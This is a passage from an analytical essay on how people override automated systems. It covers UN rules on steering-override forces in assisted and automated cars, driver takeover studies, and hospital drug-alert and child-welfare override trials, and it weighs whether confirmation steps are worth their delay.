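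People may also use less force while driving than they can produce when asked. In the gentler takeovers described at the start, drivers applied average forces of 1.7 to 4.7 N at the rim. They could presumably have pulled ten times harder, but a driver who does not know that 50 N is needed may lose time finding out.

The working group seems to have considered the matter still open. OICA submitted another paper, titled "ACSF maximum allowable override force", in November 2017, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The 50 N figure remained and may well be sensible, but the public record contains much better evidence of who proposed a limit than of why it should be 50 N rather than 30 or 70.

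### Emergency swerves and lane changes

The next version, *UN Regulation No. 79* (2018), extended the 50 N cap to emergency steering, in which the car swerves by itself to avoid a collision, and to lane changes that the driver requests with the indicator.

For emergency steering, the cap resolves part of the dilemma from the simulator experiment with soft and stiff wheels. Regulation 79 would prohibit the experiment's decoupled wheel, because no amount of force on it would override the swerve. By requiring that drivers can override the swerve, regulators have accepted that a startled driver may sometimes spoil a correct one.

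The cap does not guarantee that a driver can stop a wrong swerve in time. In the experiment, holding the stiff wheel straight against a 30-degree turn would take just over 50 N, yet all but one of the drivers who faced a wrong swerve with that wheel crashed.

Other parts of the regulation reduce the danger. An emergency swerve must not take the car across a lane marking, and on a side with no marking it may move the car at most 0.75 m. The simulated swerves went into the oncoming lane, so a legal one would usually be smaller and might need less force to resist. The car must also warn the driver no later than the start of the swerve. The warning helps the driver understand why the wheel is moving, but it gives them no extra time to react if it comes only as the swerve starts.

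For lane changes, an accidental input can start the automation instead of stopping it, for example if a sleeve catches the indicator stalk. The car begins to cross the lane marking three to five seconds after the indicator comes on, which gives the driver time to notice the mistake. This delay does little harm, because a routine lane change can wait three seconds. The driver can cancel by switching the indicator off or by steering against the motor, which takes no more than 50 N of force. The system must also abandon the change if the driver is not holding the wheel when the car is about to cross the line.

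### Driver assistance: the same ceiling, with room for small corrections

The United Nations kept the 50 N limit on the force needed to override steering assistance in Regulation 171, which came into force in September 2024. The regulation also requires that any steering input by the driver override the assistance, which, read literally, includes even a light touch. But it lets the system accommodate "minor lateral corrections", such as steering round a pothole. The assistance can also stay active during an override as long as the driver's input has priority, so a brief knock need not switch it off.

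The pedals have a relative threshold rather than a fixed one. The driver overrides the speed control by braking harder than the system is braking, or by asking for more acceleration than it is providing. If the car is already slowing at 2 m/s², a press on the brake that would slow it at 1 m/s² need not override the system, because the car is already slowing more than the driver asked. A press that would slow it at 3 m/s² must override it. This is a good way to recognise when the driver disagrees with the system, but it gives little protection against accidental overrides when the car is cruising at a steady speed, because even the lightest effective touch on the brake then brakes harder than the system.

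Regulation 171 also requires the system's actions to remain controllable given how long the driver may take to react, which a force limit doesn't take into account. Manufacturers can meet this requirement by, for example, limiting how strongly the system steers or moving the car to a safer position in its lane. They must describe their approach to the approval authority, but the regulation doesn't set a maximum number of seconds.

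The system is not allowed to assist above the country's maximum speed limit, so a driver who uses the accelerator to exceed that limit can cause the assistance to end. If the driver's hands are off the wheel then, nobody would be steering. The regulation requires the manufacturer to plan for this, for example by having the system keep steering until the driver is holding the wheel again.

#### Hands on the wheel, but not too firmly

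Under the 2024 text, the car must ask for hands on the wheel within five seconds of the driver letting go, or within ten if it can confirm that the driver is watching the road. This keeps the driver ready to intervene, but it also increases the contact that the system might mistake for an override.

The problem is worst in cars that detect hands by measuring torque. The driver must twist the wheel hard enough to show that they are there but gently enough not to override the system. The Tesla drivers who disengaged their system had nudged too hard. TRL noted that a torque sensor reportedly has most trouble detecting hands at low speed on a straight, smooth road, where drivers hardly need to steer. If a designer makes the hands-on check stricter for such roads, drivers will nudge harder, and some nudges will cross the override threshold. Regulation 171 caps the override force but does not require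 any gap between the detection and override thresholds.

Amendments in 2025 and 2026 permit hands-off driving and manoeuvres that the system starts itself. The 2024 text had left space for both. According to GlobalAutoRegs, British officials proposed in June 2025 requiring cars with hands-off lane keeping or self-initiated lane changes, as Regulation 79 defines them, to comply with the appropriate version of Regulation 171.

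Both changes affect what a force limit can achieve. With hands off the wheel, the nudging problem disappears and more of the accidental contact will come from knees and elbows, which favours a somewhat higher threshold. But a driver must then reach for the wheel before intervening, and a 50 N ceiling doesn't shorten that delay. The driver may also need to override a lane change that the car started by itself. The 2024 text calls for at least three seconds' notice of such a manoeuvre where possible, which could help more than a lower force limit would.

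### Automated lane keeping: a threshold against accidents

Under United Nations Regulation 157, the driver's steering overrides the system only when it exceeds "a reasonable threshold designed to prevent unintentional override". The manufacturer must specify a force and a duration for this threshold, and must vary it according to criteria that include whether the driver is attentive.

The car can treat the driver as attentive if any one of these is true:

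- the driver's gaze is mainly on the road ahead
- the driver is looking at the rear-view mirrors
- the driver's head movements are mainly directed towards the driving task

Manufacturers can use other criteria that are equally safe. Manufacturers who do so have to back up their choice with evidence and demonstrate the thresholds to the organisation that carries out the approval tests.

The regulation does not specify whether the threshold should be higher or lower when the driver is attentive. The expected-cost calculation suggests it should be lower, because a push on the wheel is more likely to be deliberate when the driver is looking at the road. In the worked example, the best threshold was about 12 N at the rim for an attentive driver and 17 to 18 N for an inattentive one.

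But gaze doesn't reliably show whether a driver means to steer. A driver looking at the road can still bump the wheel while reaching for a drink. A driver who looks up from a phone and grabs the wheel may start steering before the camera has confirmed where they are looking, and would then face the higher threshold when they most need the lower one. How quickly the system detects a change in gaze could therefore matter as much as the two force values.

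Unlike Regulations 79 and 171, this one sets no maximum force. It also sets no maximum duration. A manufacturer could in principle propose a threshold of 60 N for half a second. The approval body could reject that as unreasonable, but it would have no numerical limit to cite. Approval bodies might also accept different thresholds, and every country that applies the regulation would have to recognise the resulting approvals.

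#### Brake, accelerator and indicator

The other controls have their own rules, and some inputs make the system prompt the driver to take over instead of just handing over control. The table compares these rules with those for driver assistance.

| Driver's input | Driver assistance (Regulations 79 and 171) | Automated lane keeping (Regulation 157) |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Overrides, with no more than 50 N | Overrides above a threshold of force and duration |
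| Brake | Overrides if it slows the car more than the system does | The same, and a firm enough press starts a transition demand |
| Accelerator | Overrides if it asks for more than the system does | May override within limits, and a firm enough press starts a transition demand |
| Indicator | Can start an assisted lane change | A deliberate enough input starts a transition demand |

If a driver brakes harder than the system, or holds a stopped car still, the regulation requires this to override the system's speed control. It allows the accelerator to override speed control but does not require it, and pressing the pedal must not make the system break the regulation's other requirements. For instance, a driver could press the accelerator to speed up, but the system should not let this bring the car closer to the vehicle in front than the rules allow. Treating the two pedals differently makes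 sense if the driver has not been watching the road, because an unnecessary slowdown usually does less harm than unnecessary acceleration. Hard braking when another vehicle is close behind is an exception.

Regulation 157 also allows the system to reduce or suppress an input that would cause an imminent collision.

A transition demand is milder than giving up control at once. The car keeps driving while it signals the driver to take over, so a foot that slips onto the pedal while the driver's hands are off the wheel does not leave the car uncontrolled. But the demand ends only when the driver switches the system off or the car begins a manoeuvre to bring itself safely to a stop. That manoeuvre may begin 10 seconds after the demand starts. If the driver knocks the indicator stalk and ignores the warnings, the car could stop on a motorway.

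This explains why the regulation requires protection against accidentally triggering a transition demand, the system's request for the driver to take over, with the pedals or indicator. For the brake, that protection covers only the demand. The rule that lets braking override the system's speed control sets no minimum for how hard the driver must brake. If the driver's hands are off the wheel, a light touch on the brake could therefore slow the car without triggering a transition demand, and the system would keep steering. If the driver is holding the wheel, braking harder than the system switches the whole system off, so an accidental press could end the automated steering too.

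Moving the indicator stalk can thus have opposite effects in the same car. Under driver assistance it can request a lane change, while under automated lane keeping it signals that the driver may want to take over. A driver who forgets which mode is on, as several did in the Gothenburg study, could expect the car to change lanes and instead be told to drive.

### Regulation 185 and cars without an available driver

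The UN adopted Regulation 185 in June 2026. The period for objections lasts six months, so the regulation cannot come into force before the end of December. The working group has already listed user deactivation for revision, so the first version may not last.

A threshold for the steering wheel is harder to define for this wider range of vehicles. Some will have a person in the driving seat who must be ready to take over, and the approach in Regulation 157 is a natural starting point for them. Others may carry only passengers. A passenger's tug on the wheel could be a reason to stop the car safely, but rarely a good reason to hand over the steering. In a vehicle without a steering wheel, the designer would have to set a threshold for a button or a spoken command instead.

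### From a ceiling to a floor

Regulations 79 and 171 set a maximum for the force needed to override the steering, so that a driver's attempt to intervene doesn't fail. Regulation 157 requires the driver's input to exceed a minimum, which helps prevent accidental disengagement. The requirements differ because accidental disengagement is more dangerous when the driver is allowed to look away from the road.

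The expected-cost calculation supports raising the threshold, but not removing the upper limit. An inattentive driver may still look up and see a hazard that the car has missed, and will then have less time to find out how hard to pull. The highest threshold in the worked example was only 18 N, so a rule could require protection against accidental contact and still cap the force at 50 N without excluding any of the example's recommended thresholds. The numbers in that example are invented, and real knocks may be stronger, but they would have to be much stronger before a required minimum conflicted with a 50 N maximum.

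The rules for driver assistance have the opposite gap, because they set no minimum effort for an override. Regulators may have left this out because they expected drivers to notice when the assistance stopped, but the Gothenburg drivers who switched it off by accident were slow to realise it. A clear signal that the assistance has stopped could solve much of this problem without making the override harder, as the aircraft accidents also suggest.

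A car that offers both assisted and automated driving has to satisfy both sets of rules with one steering wheel. Its maker could legally let the driver override the assistance with 10 N and require 40 N for half a second during automated driving. Each setting might be reasonable for its own mode, but a driver used to the lighter pull would probably try it first during automated driving, and it would not work. Using similar forces in both modes would avoid this, and the designer could then rely more on duration, gaze and hand contact to reject accidental inputs during automated driving.

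## Which action should count as an override, and should it need confirmation?

The designer of an automated car has to decide which controls let the driver override it, such as the steering wheel, a pedal or a button. People reach for some controls faster than others, so the choice affects how soon an override takes effect and whether there is time for a confirmation step.

### Pedal, button or steering wheel

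*Comparative safety analysis of take-over control mechanisms of conditionally automated vehicles* (Karimi, Barbin and colleagues, 2025) compared the three take-over mechanisms in a driving simulator at Nord University in Norway. Thirty drivers aged 23 to 38 let the car drive itself at 110 km/h, with hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals. The system signalled them to take over five seconds before they reached the place where they had to act.

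Each driver made three runs, and on each run only one control worked: the pedals, a button on the steering wheel, or the wheel itself. Drivers practised with that control just beforehand. On every run they took over to leave one motorway and again to join another. On the last run they also came round a bend to find two crashed vehicles in their lane, about 150 m ahead. Ten drivers faced this emergency with each control.

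The table gives average takeover times and the average of each driver's shortest time to collision, which is the distance to the crashed vehicles divided by the car's speed.

| Measure | Pedals | Button | Steering wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover time, leaving the motorway | 1.61 s | 1.55 s | 2.66 s |
| Takeover time, joining the motorway | 1.40 s | 1.69 s | 2.38 s |
| Takeover time, crash ahead | 1.04 s | 2.49 s | 2.00 s |
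| Shortest time to collision, crash ahead | 3.07 s | 1.35 s | 1.81 s |
| Collisions | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

In the emergency, drivers took control 1.45 seconds sooner with the pedals than with the button. The car travels 44 m in that time. The researchers suggest that drivers rarely use a button to take control in everyday driving and need longer to find it under stress.

The wheel was the slowest control for leaving and joining the motorway. Steering may take more thought than braking, because a driver who steers could hit a vehicle alongside. Drivers may also have waited to turn the wheel until the car reached the slip road, but they could press a pedal or button straight away.

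The pedals have an advantage in the emergency partly because pressing the brake takes control and slows the car in one action, while a driver who presses the button still has to brake or steer. The safety measure, time to collision, also favours braking because slowing down directly increases it. A driver who changed lanes smoothly at full speed could pass the crash safely and still record a short time to collision.

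The evidence against the button is weaker than it looks from the averages. One driver took 6.64 seconds to press it, and without that driver the average would be 2.03 seconds, almost the same as for the wheel. With ten drivers in each group, the difference between three collisions and none could also be due to chance. But drivers who used the pedals had a significantly longer time to collision than those who used either of the other controls.

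Drivers also preferred the pedals, which 26 of the 30 liked best, compared with three for the button and one for the wheel. All but one wanted the pedals to work as an override in their own car, some together with another control. None had anything else to do while the car drove itself, so the experiment does not show how quickly someone holding a phone or sitting with their legs crossed would reach each control.

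### What drivers do when every control works

In most cars, the driver does not have to remember which control is active. Karimi and colleagues describe earlier experiments that let drivers choose which control to use. In one, by Louw and colleagues in 2015, drivers in heavy fog mostly braked, whether or not a collision was likely. Steering was the second most common response, and only a few drivers pressed the button. In light fog with no emergency, they steered most often, then used the button, and braked least. Gold and colleagues found in 2013 that drivers steered more, relative to braking, when they had more time.

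A car that accepted only an override button would not respond to braking, which is what most drivers do first when they are worried. They would have to notice that braking had not worked, remember the button and find it. An emergency override should be an action the driver would take anyway.

The quickest way to take over doesn't always lead to the best driving afterwards. Petermeijer and colleagues found in 2017 that drivers who took over by braking then took longer to change lanes and turned the wheel further than those who took over by steering. In a study by Zeeb and colleagues, however, a demanding mental task made steering interventions slower and worse but had no significant effect on braking. Braking seems to be the more dependable first reaction, but it is the wrong one if a lorry is close behind and the next lane is clear, so drivers need to be able to override the system with either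 control.

Letting more controls trigger an override also means more accidental overrides. If the wheel, the pedals and a button each caused two accidental disengagements per 1,000 hours, a car that responded to any of them would have six. Extra protection does the least harm on the button, because drivers need that control least in an emergency.

### Protecting the off switch

The United Nations rule for automated lane keeping suggests three ways to protect the button, each suited to a different kind of accident:

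- A long press rejects a brief touch from a sleeve, but not a forearm resting on the button.
- A double press rejects the resting forearm, but something that knocks the button repeatedly could still trigger it.
- Two simultaneous inputs, such as buttons on opposite sides of the wheel, reject most contact by one hand. They are also the hardest for a driver who has only one hand free.

A rough calculation shows how much a double press can help. Suppose that something knocks the button once every 100 hours and that the second press must come within half a second. If the knocks were independent, the chance of another one arriving in time would be:

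0.5 seconds ÷ 360,000 seconds = about 1 in 720,000

Requiring a second press protects against accidental overrides much less than it would if knocks were independent, because a sleeve that catches the button once can easily catch it again. If only one knock in 20 came with a second, the requirement would still prevent 19 in 20 accidental overrides. It delays a deliberate override by up to half a second, which matters little if the driver can brake or steer in the meantime.

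The rule also requires the driver to be in control of the steering when the system switches off. A manufacturer can ensure this by putting the button on the steering wheel or by having the system check that the driver is holding the wheel. The check is the stronger protection, because a driver can press a button on the wheel without holding the rim. It also acts as a confirmation without adding a delay, since a driver who means to take over will normally be holding the wheel already, while a passenger who leans across and presses the button will not.

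What counts as an override also depends on whether the car has asked the driver to take over. During such a request, called a transition demand, the system can switch off as soon as an attentive driver takes hold of the wheel, without any steering, braking or button press. Taking hold of the wheel then very probably means that the driver is responding, but at other times it is weak evidence because the driver might only be shifting position. The expected-cost calculation also supports a lower threshold during a transition demand, because more of the inputs are deliberate.

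Cars approved under the rule must record whether the driver switched the system off with the button, the wheel, the brake or the accelerator. These records could show which controls people use on real roads, but not whether they meant to switch the system off. A driver who switches it back on a few seconds later may well have switched it off by accident.

### A speed limiter that gives way to the accelerator

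European law applies a similar idea to intelligent speed assistance, which works out the speed limit from road signs or a map and then either warns the driver or holds the car back. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), a system that holds the car back must let the driver override it with a positive action, such as pressing the accelerator "harder or deeper". The manufacturer may not make pressing the pedal to the floor the only way to override, although drivers can choose that stricter setting.

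The ban on a floor-only override makes sense because pressing the pedal also accelerates the car. A driver finishing an overtake may need only another 5 km/h, but would have to demand full power if the override required pressing the pedal to the floor. The regulation specifies no force or distance for "harder or deeper", so manufacturers can still choose how much resistance the driver feels. In *Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published*, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) calls systems that cut engine power in this way the most effective and appreciated kind, and says several vehicles have had them since 2015.

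This override is temporary, and the limiter resumes when, for example, the car's speed falls back to the limit. Switching the system off is a separate action, and the system then stays off until the driver next starts the car. When the regulation was a draft, ETSC argued that switching off should take a sequence of actions, so that drivers could more easily distinguish it from a temporary override.

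The proposal makes sense given the consequences of each mistake. If a driver presses the accelerator too hard by accident, the limiter resumes once the car slows down. If the driver switches the system off by accident, it could stay off for the whole journey. But a sequence of steps on a touchscreen would take the driver's eyes off the road each time. The final regulation requires only that switching the system back on take no more actions than switching it off, and sets no minimum number of steps for switching it off.

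Making a system harder to switch off would also not fix what people dislike about it. ETSC cites a survey by the car manufacturers' association in which drivers were 90% likely to switch off a system with audible warnings.

Data collected under the regulation may eventually show how drivers use both options. Manufacturers must report the share of time or distance people drive with the system on and off, and the share they drive while observing the speed limit or overriding it. The European Commission was due to receive combined figures every six months for two years from July 2024. If drivers of cars with an easy override switched the system off less often, that would be good evidence for keeping the override easy.

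### A drug alert that was almost impossible to override

Researchers have tested confirmation more thoroughly in hospitals than in cars. When a doctor orders a drug on a computer, the software may warn about a dangerous combination. The doctor overrides the warning by ordering the drug anyway, and the designer decides how much work this takes. If overriding is too easy, doctors may click past a warning without reading it, but if it is too hard, a patient may not get a drug that they need.

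Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects*, describe a trial of a very strict alert at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals. The alert concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic combination trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed.

The researchers randomly divided nearly 2,000 resident doctors and nurse practitioners into two groups. In the comparison group, pharmacists followed the hospital's existing policy of phoning the clinician to warn about the combination. In the other group, the software blocked the order. To get past the block, a clinician had to phone the pharmacy or state that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. Clinicians used the pneumonia exception for only seven alerts.

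The researchers counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not order the drug again within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57%) with the block, compared with 20 of 148 (14%) in the comparison group. Both arrangements could involve a phone call between clinician and pharmacist. Under the hospital's usual policy, the order went ahead unless the clinician changed it, whereas the block stopped the order unless the clinician acted. This change in the default probably explains much of the difference.

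#### Why the trial stopped early

The ethics board had at first questioned whether the trial was ethical, because it seemed wrong to deny the comparison group such an obviously useful alert. After about six months, the same board stopped the trial because of what had happened to four patients in the group with the block:

- One patient received the antibiotic three days late.
- A critically ill patient did not receive the antibiotic as a preventive treatment.
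- Two patients received warfarin late, one by a day and the other by three days.

Penn Medicine said none of the four patients was harmed as a result. But a delay in preventing clots or infection can be serious.

If the clinicians with the block had responded like the comparison group, they would have dropped about 26 orders instead of 111. The block therefore stopped roughly 85 more orders, or about 21 for each patient whose treatment suffered. Whether this was a good trade depends on how many of those orders would have caused severe bleeding, which the trial did not measure. Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether the benefits outweighed the harms.

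The count also makes the block look better than it was. It treats an order that a clinician abandoned as a success, even if the patient needed the drug. The 194 alerts involved only 52 patients, so many came from repeat orders for the same patient. Four of 52 patients is nearly 8%, which is much more worrying than four of 194 alerts.

The block also became less effective with time. Clinicians gave the desired response most often in the first three months and less and less often after that, although the two groups still differed at the end.

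### Does it help to ask for a reason?

A hospital can instead let the order through once the clinician gives a reason. The same research team tested this with warfarin and painkillers such as ibuprofen, which also raise the risk of bleeding. The alert made the prescriber pause and enter a specific "reason for override", according to the trial's registry entry, Veeva's *Warfarin and non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAID) customized alert*. The comparison group saw a standard alert that required no response.

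Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, found no benefit.

| Combination | What the clinician had to do to go ahead | Order dropped, new alert | Order dropped, comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin and antibiotic | Phone a pharmacist or give the one accepted reason | 111 of 194 (57%) | 20 of 148 (14%) |
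| Warfarin and painkiller | Enter a reason | 114 of 464 (25%) | 154 of 560 (28%) |

The second trial's 95% confidence interval runs from a 31% reduction in the odds of an unwanted order to more than a doubling, so a reduction as large as the strict alert's 88% is very unlikely. The trials involved different drugs and comparison groups, so the extra step may not explain the whole difference between the two alerts.

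#### How often clinicians override alerts

Clinicians override an estimated 80% of alerts about drug interactions, according to a review of 44 studies, *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025). The rate in individual studies ranged from 55% to 96%.

Many of these overrides are correct, because the patient already takes both drugs safely or the doctor plans to watch for side effects. In an older study of primary care, *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, 158 of 496 overrides (32%) were inappropriate. If that share held for the 80% of alerts overridden in the review, about a quarter of all alerts would end in an inappropriate override and more than half in a reasonable one. This is only an illustration, since the inappropriate share in other studies ranged from 3% to over 90%. Still, making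 every override harder could obstruct more good decisions than bad ones.

Clinicians often give uninformative reasons for overriding alerts. "Will monitor" is among the most common, and the software usually can't check whether anyone does. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* examined more than four million overrides in two Saudi hospitals. Staff gave no reason for 38% of them and chose "physician approved override" from a menu for another 43%. They typed their own reason for fewer than one in 200, and 68% of those entries were nonsense, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

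Typed comments can still help alert designers. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a study of alerts about blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, clinicians left 98 comments. Some wrote that the patient could not tolerate the recommended drug or that another doctor was responsible. Designers could use such comments to stop the alert from appearing in those cases, even if writing them changed nobody's decision.

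#### When colleagues can read the reason

Asking for a reason worked better in a trial on antibiotics, which doctors often prescribe for colds and other infections that antibiotics don't treat. The trial's protocol, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, describes an alert that summarised the relevant guideline when a doctor ordered an antibiotic for one of these infections. A doctor who still wanted to prescribe had to type a reason instead of choosing one from a menu. The software copied the reason into the patient's record, where colleagues could see it. If the doctor left the box empty, the software recorded that they had given no justification. If they cancelled the prescription, it added nothing to the record.

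The rate of inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% among doctors who had to justify themselves, according to MDedge's *Behavioral interventions cut inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*. It also fell in the comparison group, from 24.1% to 13.1%, perhaps because those doctors knew that researchers were watching or because prescribing was changing anyway. Requiring a justification therefore accounts for about 7 of the 18 percentage points, which is still a large effect because the rate would otherwise have been about 12%.

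Several things could explain why this succeeded and the painkiller alert failed. Doctors knew that colleagues might read what they wrote, and an empty box looked bad. They could not pick a stock phrase. Following the alert also carried little risk, because a patient with a cold rarely comes to harm without an antibiotic. No trial has separated these explanations.

A later trial in 60 practices supports the idea that reputation matters. Its software warned doctors about the harms of unnecessary tests and treatment in older patients and appealed to their social and reputational concerns. HealthDay's *Clinician Decision Support Can Reduce Unspecified Testing in Primary Care* (2024) reported fewer unnecessary tests and less overtreatment of diabetes than with education alone. Because the software combined several messages, the trial does not show how much each contributed.

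### Asking a supervisor

An organisation can also require a second person to approve an override. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has done this since 2016 with a tool that scores reports of child abuse and neglect from 1 to 20. Staff who take the calls decide whether to open an investigation, and they can disagree with most scores. For the highest scores, the default is to investigate, and only a supervisor can decide otherwise.

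The approval step makes it harder to dismiss a high-scoring report than to investigate one. This protects children in the cases that the tool rates as most dangerous, but it also makes unnecessary investigations more likely when the tool scores a family too high.

The Associated Press reported in 2022 that staff had disagreed with the tool about a third of the time. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied what staff did when a fault made the tool show some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to reject it.

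Cheng and colleagues found in 2022 that following the tool alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the investigation rates for Black and white children, and that staff reduced it to 9 points. This result covers all the staff's decisions, including the many that needed no approval. Neither study randomly assigned which cases needed a supervisor's approval, so they cannot show whether the approval step itself improved decisions.

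### When is confirmation worth the delay?

These examples fit a simple extension of the expected-cost calculation. A confirmation step is worth adding when:

mistaken overrides it stops × harm of each > correct overrides it stops × harm of each + harm from delaying the rest

Suppose a confirmation step stops half of all mistaken overrides and 5% of correct ones (these figures are invented). If 32 of every 100 overrides are mistaken, as in the primary care study, the step stops 16 mistaken overrides and about three correct ones. Ignoring delay, it is then worthwhile unless stopping a correct override does almost five times as much harm as allowing a mistaken one. If only five of every 100 are mistaken, the step stops two or three mistaken overrides and about five correct ones, so it does more harm than good unless allowing a mistaken override is about twice as harmful as stopping a correct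 one.

Confirmation makes sense when a doctor prescribes antibiotics for a cold, because many of these prescriptions are mistaken, the doctor has time to type a sentence, and dropping the order rarely hurts the patient. It is a bad idea when a driver overrides the system to avoid a crash, since the driver is probably right and has no time to confirm.

The warfarin alert is harder to judge because most of the patients it covered could wait while the clinician phoned a pharmacist, but a few needed the drug urgently. The alert's text allowed for urgent need, but the clinician still had to phone the pharmacist.

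A confirmation step becomes less useful when people see it often. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that frequent false alerts can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians miss the alerts that matter. In the formula, habitual clicking reduces the number of mistaken overrides that the step stops, perhaps almost to zero, but barely reduces the delay because everyone still has to click. Approval prompts in software agents carry the same risk.

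Designers can limit this by asking for confirmation less often. A trial protocol published in 2026, *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)*, requires doctors to justify certain opioid prescriptions, such as a high dose or a first prescription in over a year, but only if a machine-learning model predicts that the patient has a raised risk of overdose. This should make each request more likely to matter if the model finds the right patients, but the doctor sees no request for a patient the model misses.

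An alert can also make the safer choice easier instead of making the override harder. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* studied alerts for patients whose genes affect how they process certain painkillers. The alert removed the unsuitable drug by default and offered naproxen in its place, so a clinician who agreed with the warning did not have to look for another painkiller.

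Where an override is urgent but a mistake would be harmful, a designer could let it take effect at once and ask for confirmation afterwards. A hospital could release the first dose of warfarin immediately and have a pharmacist review the order before the next dose. A car could switch off its driving system as soon as the driver steers, then ask whether to keep it off.

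## Does an override switch the system off, and what may bring it back?

When a driver steers round a pothole and then relaxes, the re-engagement rule determines whether and how the car starts steering again. It can also affect how willing the driver is to intervene.

### Four things that can follow an override

| After the override | What brings the system back | Mistake it invites |
|---|---|---|
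| The system resumes by itself | The driver stops steering or lifts off the accelerator | The car acts again while the driver still wants control |
| The system waits in standby | A command, such as a button press | The driver thinks the system is helping when it is only waiting |
| The system switches off | The driver switches it on again | The driver does not notice, or tolerates poor steering to avoid losing the system |
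| The system locks the driver out | A new journey, or at least a restart of the car | The driver goes without help long after the reason has passed |

Standby and off can feel the same, because the car does not steer or control its speed in either. Under the United Nations rule on driver assistance, Regulation 171, a system in standby is still on and may become active when conditions allow, but only a deliberate action by the driver can bring a system out of off mode. The rule also requires manufacturers to prevent rapid switching between standby and active, which could otherwise happen where lane markings come and go.

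A system that turns itself back on after an override can be dangerous, as in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where MCAS could resume seconds after the pilots had interrupted it.

Carmakers' driver-assistance systems respond differently when the driver steers. Nissan's ProPILOT Assist keeps working, General Motors' Super Cruise pauses until the driver stops steering, and Tesla's Autopilot switches its steering off, according to *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by car insurers.

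### Do drivers steer less when steering switches the system off?

If every small correction switches the system off, the driver has to switch it back on each time, perhaps several times in a few miles. Some drivers may decide to let the car drift a little instead of correcting it.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated Tesla's Autopilot and found that it resisted when a driver tried to adjust the steering, then switched its steering off. The other makers' systems that NHTSA tested paused and came back without any further action by the driver. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) concludes that Tesla's design "can discourage drivers' involvement in the driving task". The agency based this judgement on its tests of the cars and did not run an experiment on drivers.

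#### A simulator experiment

Mok, Johns and colleagues ran an experiment at Stanford University, described in *Take the Wheel* (2016). Twenty adults supervised a simulated car that weaved within its lane four times, for ten seconds each time. Half of them could intervene only by pressing a button that switched the automation off. The other half could also hold the steering wheel, which gave them temporary control until they let go. The car ignored any grip shorter than half a second, to reject accidental touches.

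Nine of the ten drivers who could intervene without switching the automation off intervened at least once, compared with five of the ten who had to switch it off to intervene. Some drivers said afterwards that the car had not been "driving badly enough to turn off the autonomous mode".

The evidence is weaker than it appears from these numbers. The paper gives a p-value of 0.05, but Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to such small groups, gives 0.14. A second study found almost no difference among high school students (seven drivers against six) and none among people aged 60 to 77 (three against three). The researchers had also told everyone to let the automation do most of the driving, which may have made the drivers reluctant to switch it off.

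The two groups also used different controls, so the drawback of switching off may not explain the whole difference. Grabbing the wheel comes more naturally than pressing a button. Of the five adults who intervened when only the button worked, four tried the wheel first.

#### What owners say they would do

*Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024), an IIHS study, surveyed 1,260 Tesla, General Motors (GM), Ford and Nissan owners who use the lane-centring systems in their cars. The Ford and Nissan systems stayed on while the driver steered within the lane, which is called cooperative steering. Tesla's system switched off when the driver steered. GM's paused, and resumed only once the driver had brought the car back to the centre of the lane and the system could detect the lane markings.

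The owners watched videos of a car like theirs driving itself along a motorway. In one, the road was clear. In another, the car overtook a pickup and trailer travelling right on the lane line. In a third, the pickup swerved in and out of its lane before the car passed it. The table shows what owners said they would do with the assistance on.

| Response | Tesla | GM | Ford | Nissan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
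| Steer to one side, clear road | 11% | 16% | 22% | 22% |
| Steer to one side, pickup on the line | 27% | 33% | 39% | 37% |
| Steer to one side, pickup swerving | 33% | 33% | 44% | 41% |
| No hands on the wheel, clear road | 7% | 9% | 11% | 4% |
| No hands on the wheel, pickup on the line | 8% | 10% | 7% | 4% |
| No hands on the wheel, pickup swerving | 9% | 11% | 7% | 3% |

With the swerving pickup, owners of cooperative systems were 29% more likely to say they would steer to one side (95% confidence interval 12% to 46%). They were also 48% less likely to say they would have no hands on the wheel, though few owners in either group said this (roughly 5 in 100, compared with 10 in 100). On the clear road, cooperative steering made no detectable difference to whether owners kept their hands on the wheel.

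The survey recorded what owners said they would do, and people who buy different cars may drive differently anyway. On the clear road without assistance, 27% to 29% of Ford and Nissan owners said they would steer to one side, compared with 16% to 19% of Tesla and GM owners. The researchers adjusted for this in the steering results, but a survey of four makes cannot separate the effect of cooperative steering from the effects of other differences between the makes.

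The results are also weak evidence about switching off in particular, because owners of GM's system, which only pauses, answered much more like Tesla owners than like Ford or Nissan owners. The difference seems to depend on whether the assistance keeps working while the driver steers. If so, a system that pauses and returns by itself may also lose some of the benefit.

Most owners of every make, including Tesla, believed that their system stayed on when they steered. Owners who believed this can't have been avoiding steering to keep the system on. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the design influences drivers without their recognising it. For example, drivers may get used to steering with a system that accommodates them, even if they couldn't describe how it works.

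The evidence makes it likely that some drivers correct the car less when doing so interrupts the assistance, but nobody has measured this effect on real roads. IIHS nevertheless includes cooperative steering as one of the seven categories in its ratings of driver-assistance safeguards.

### When steering help ends but speed control continues

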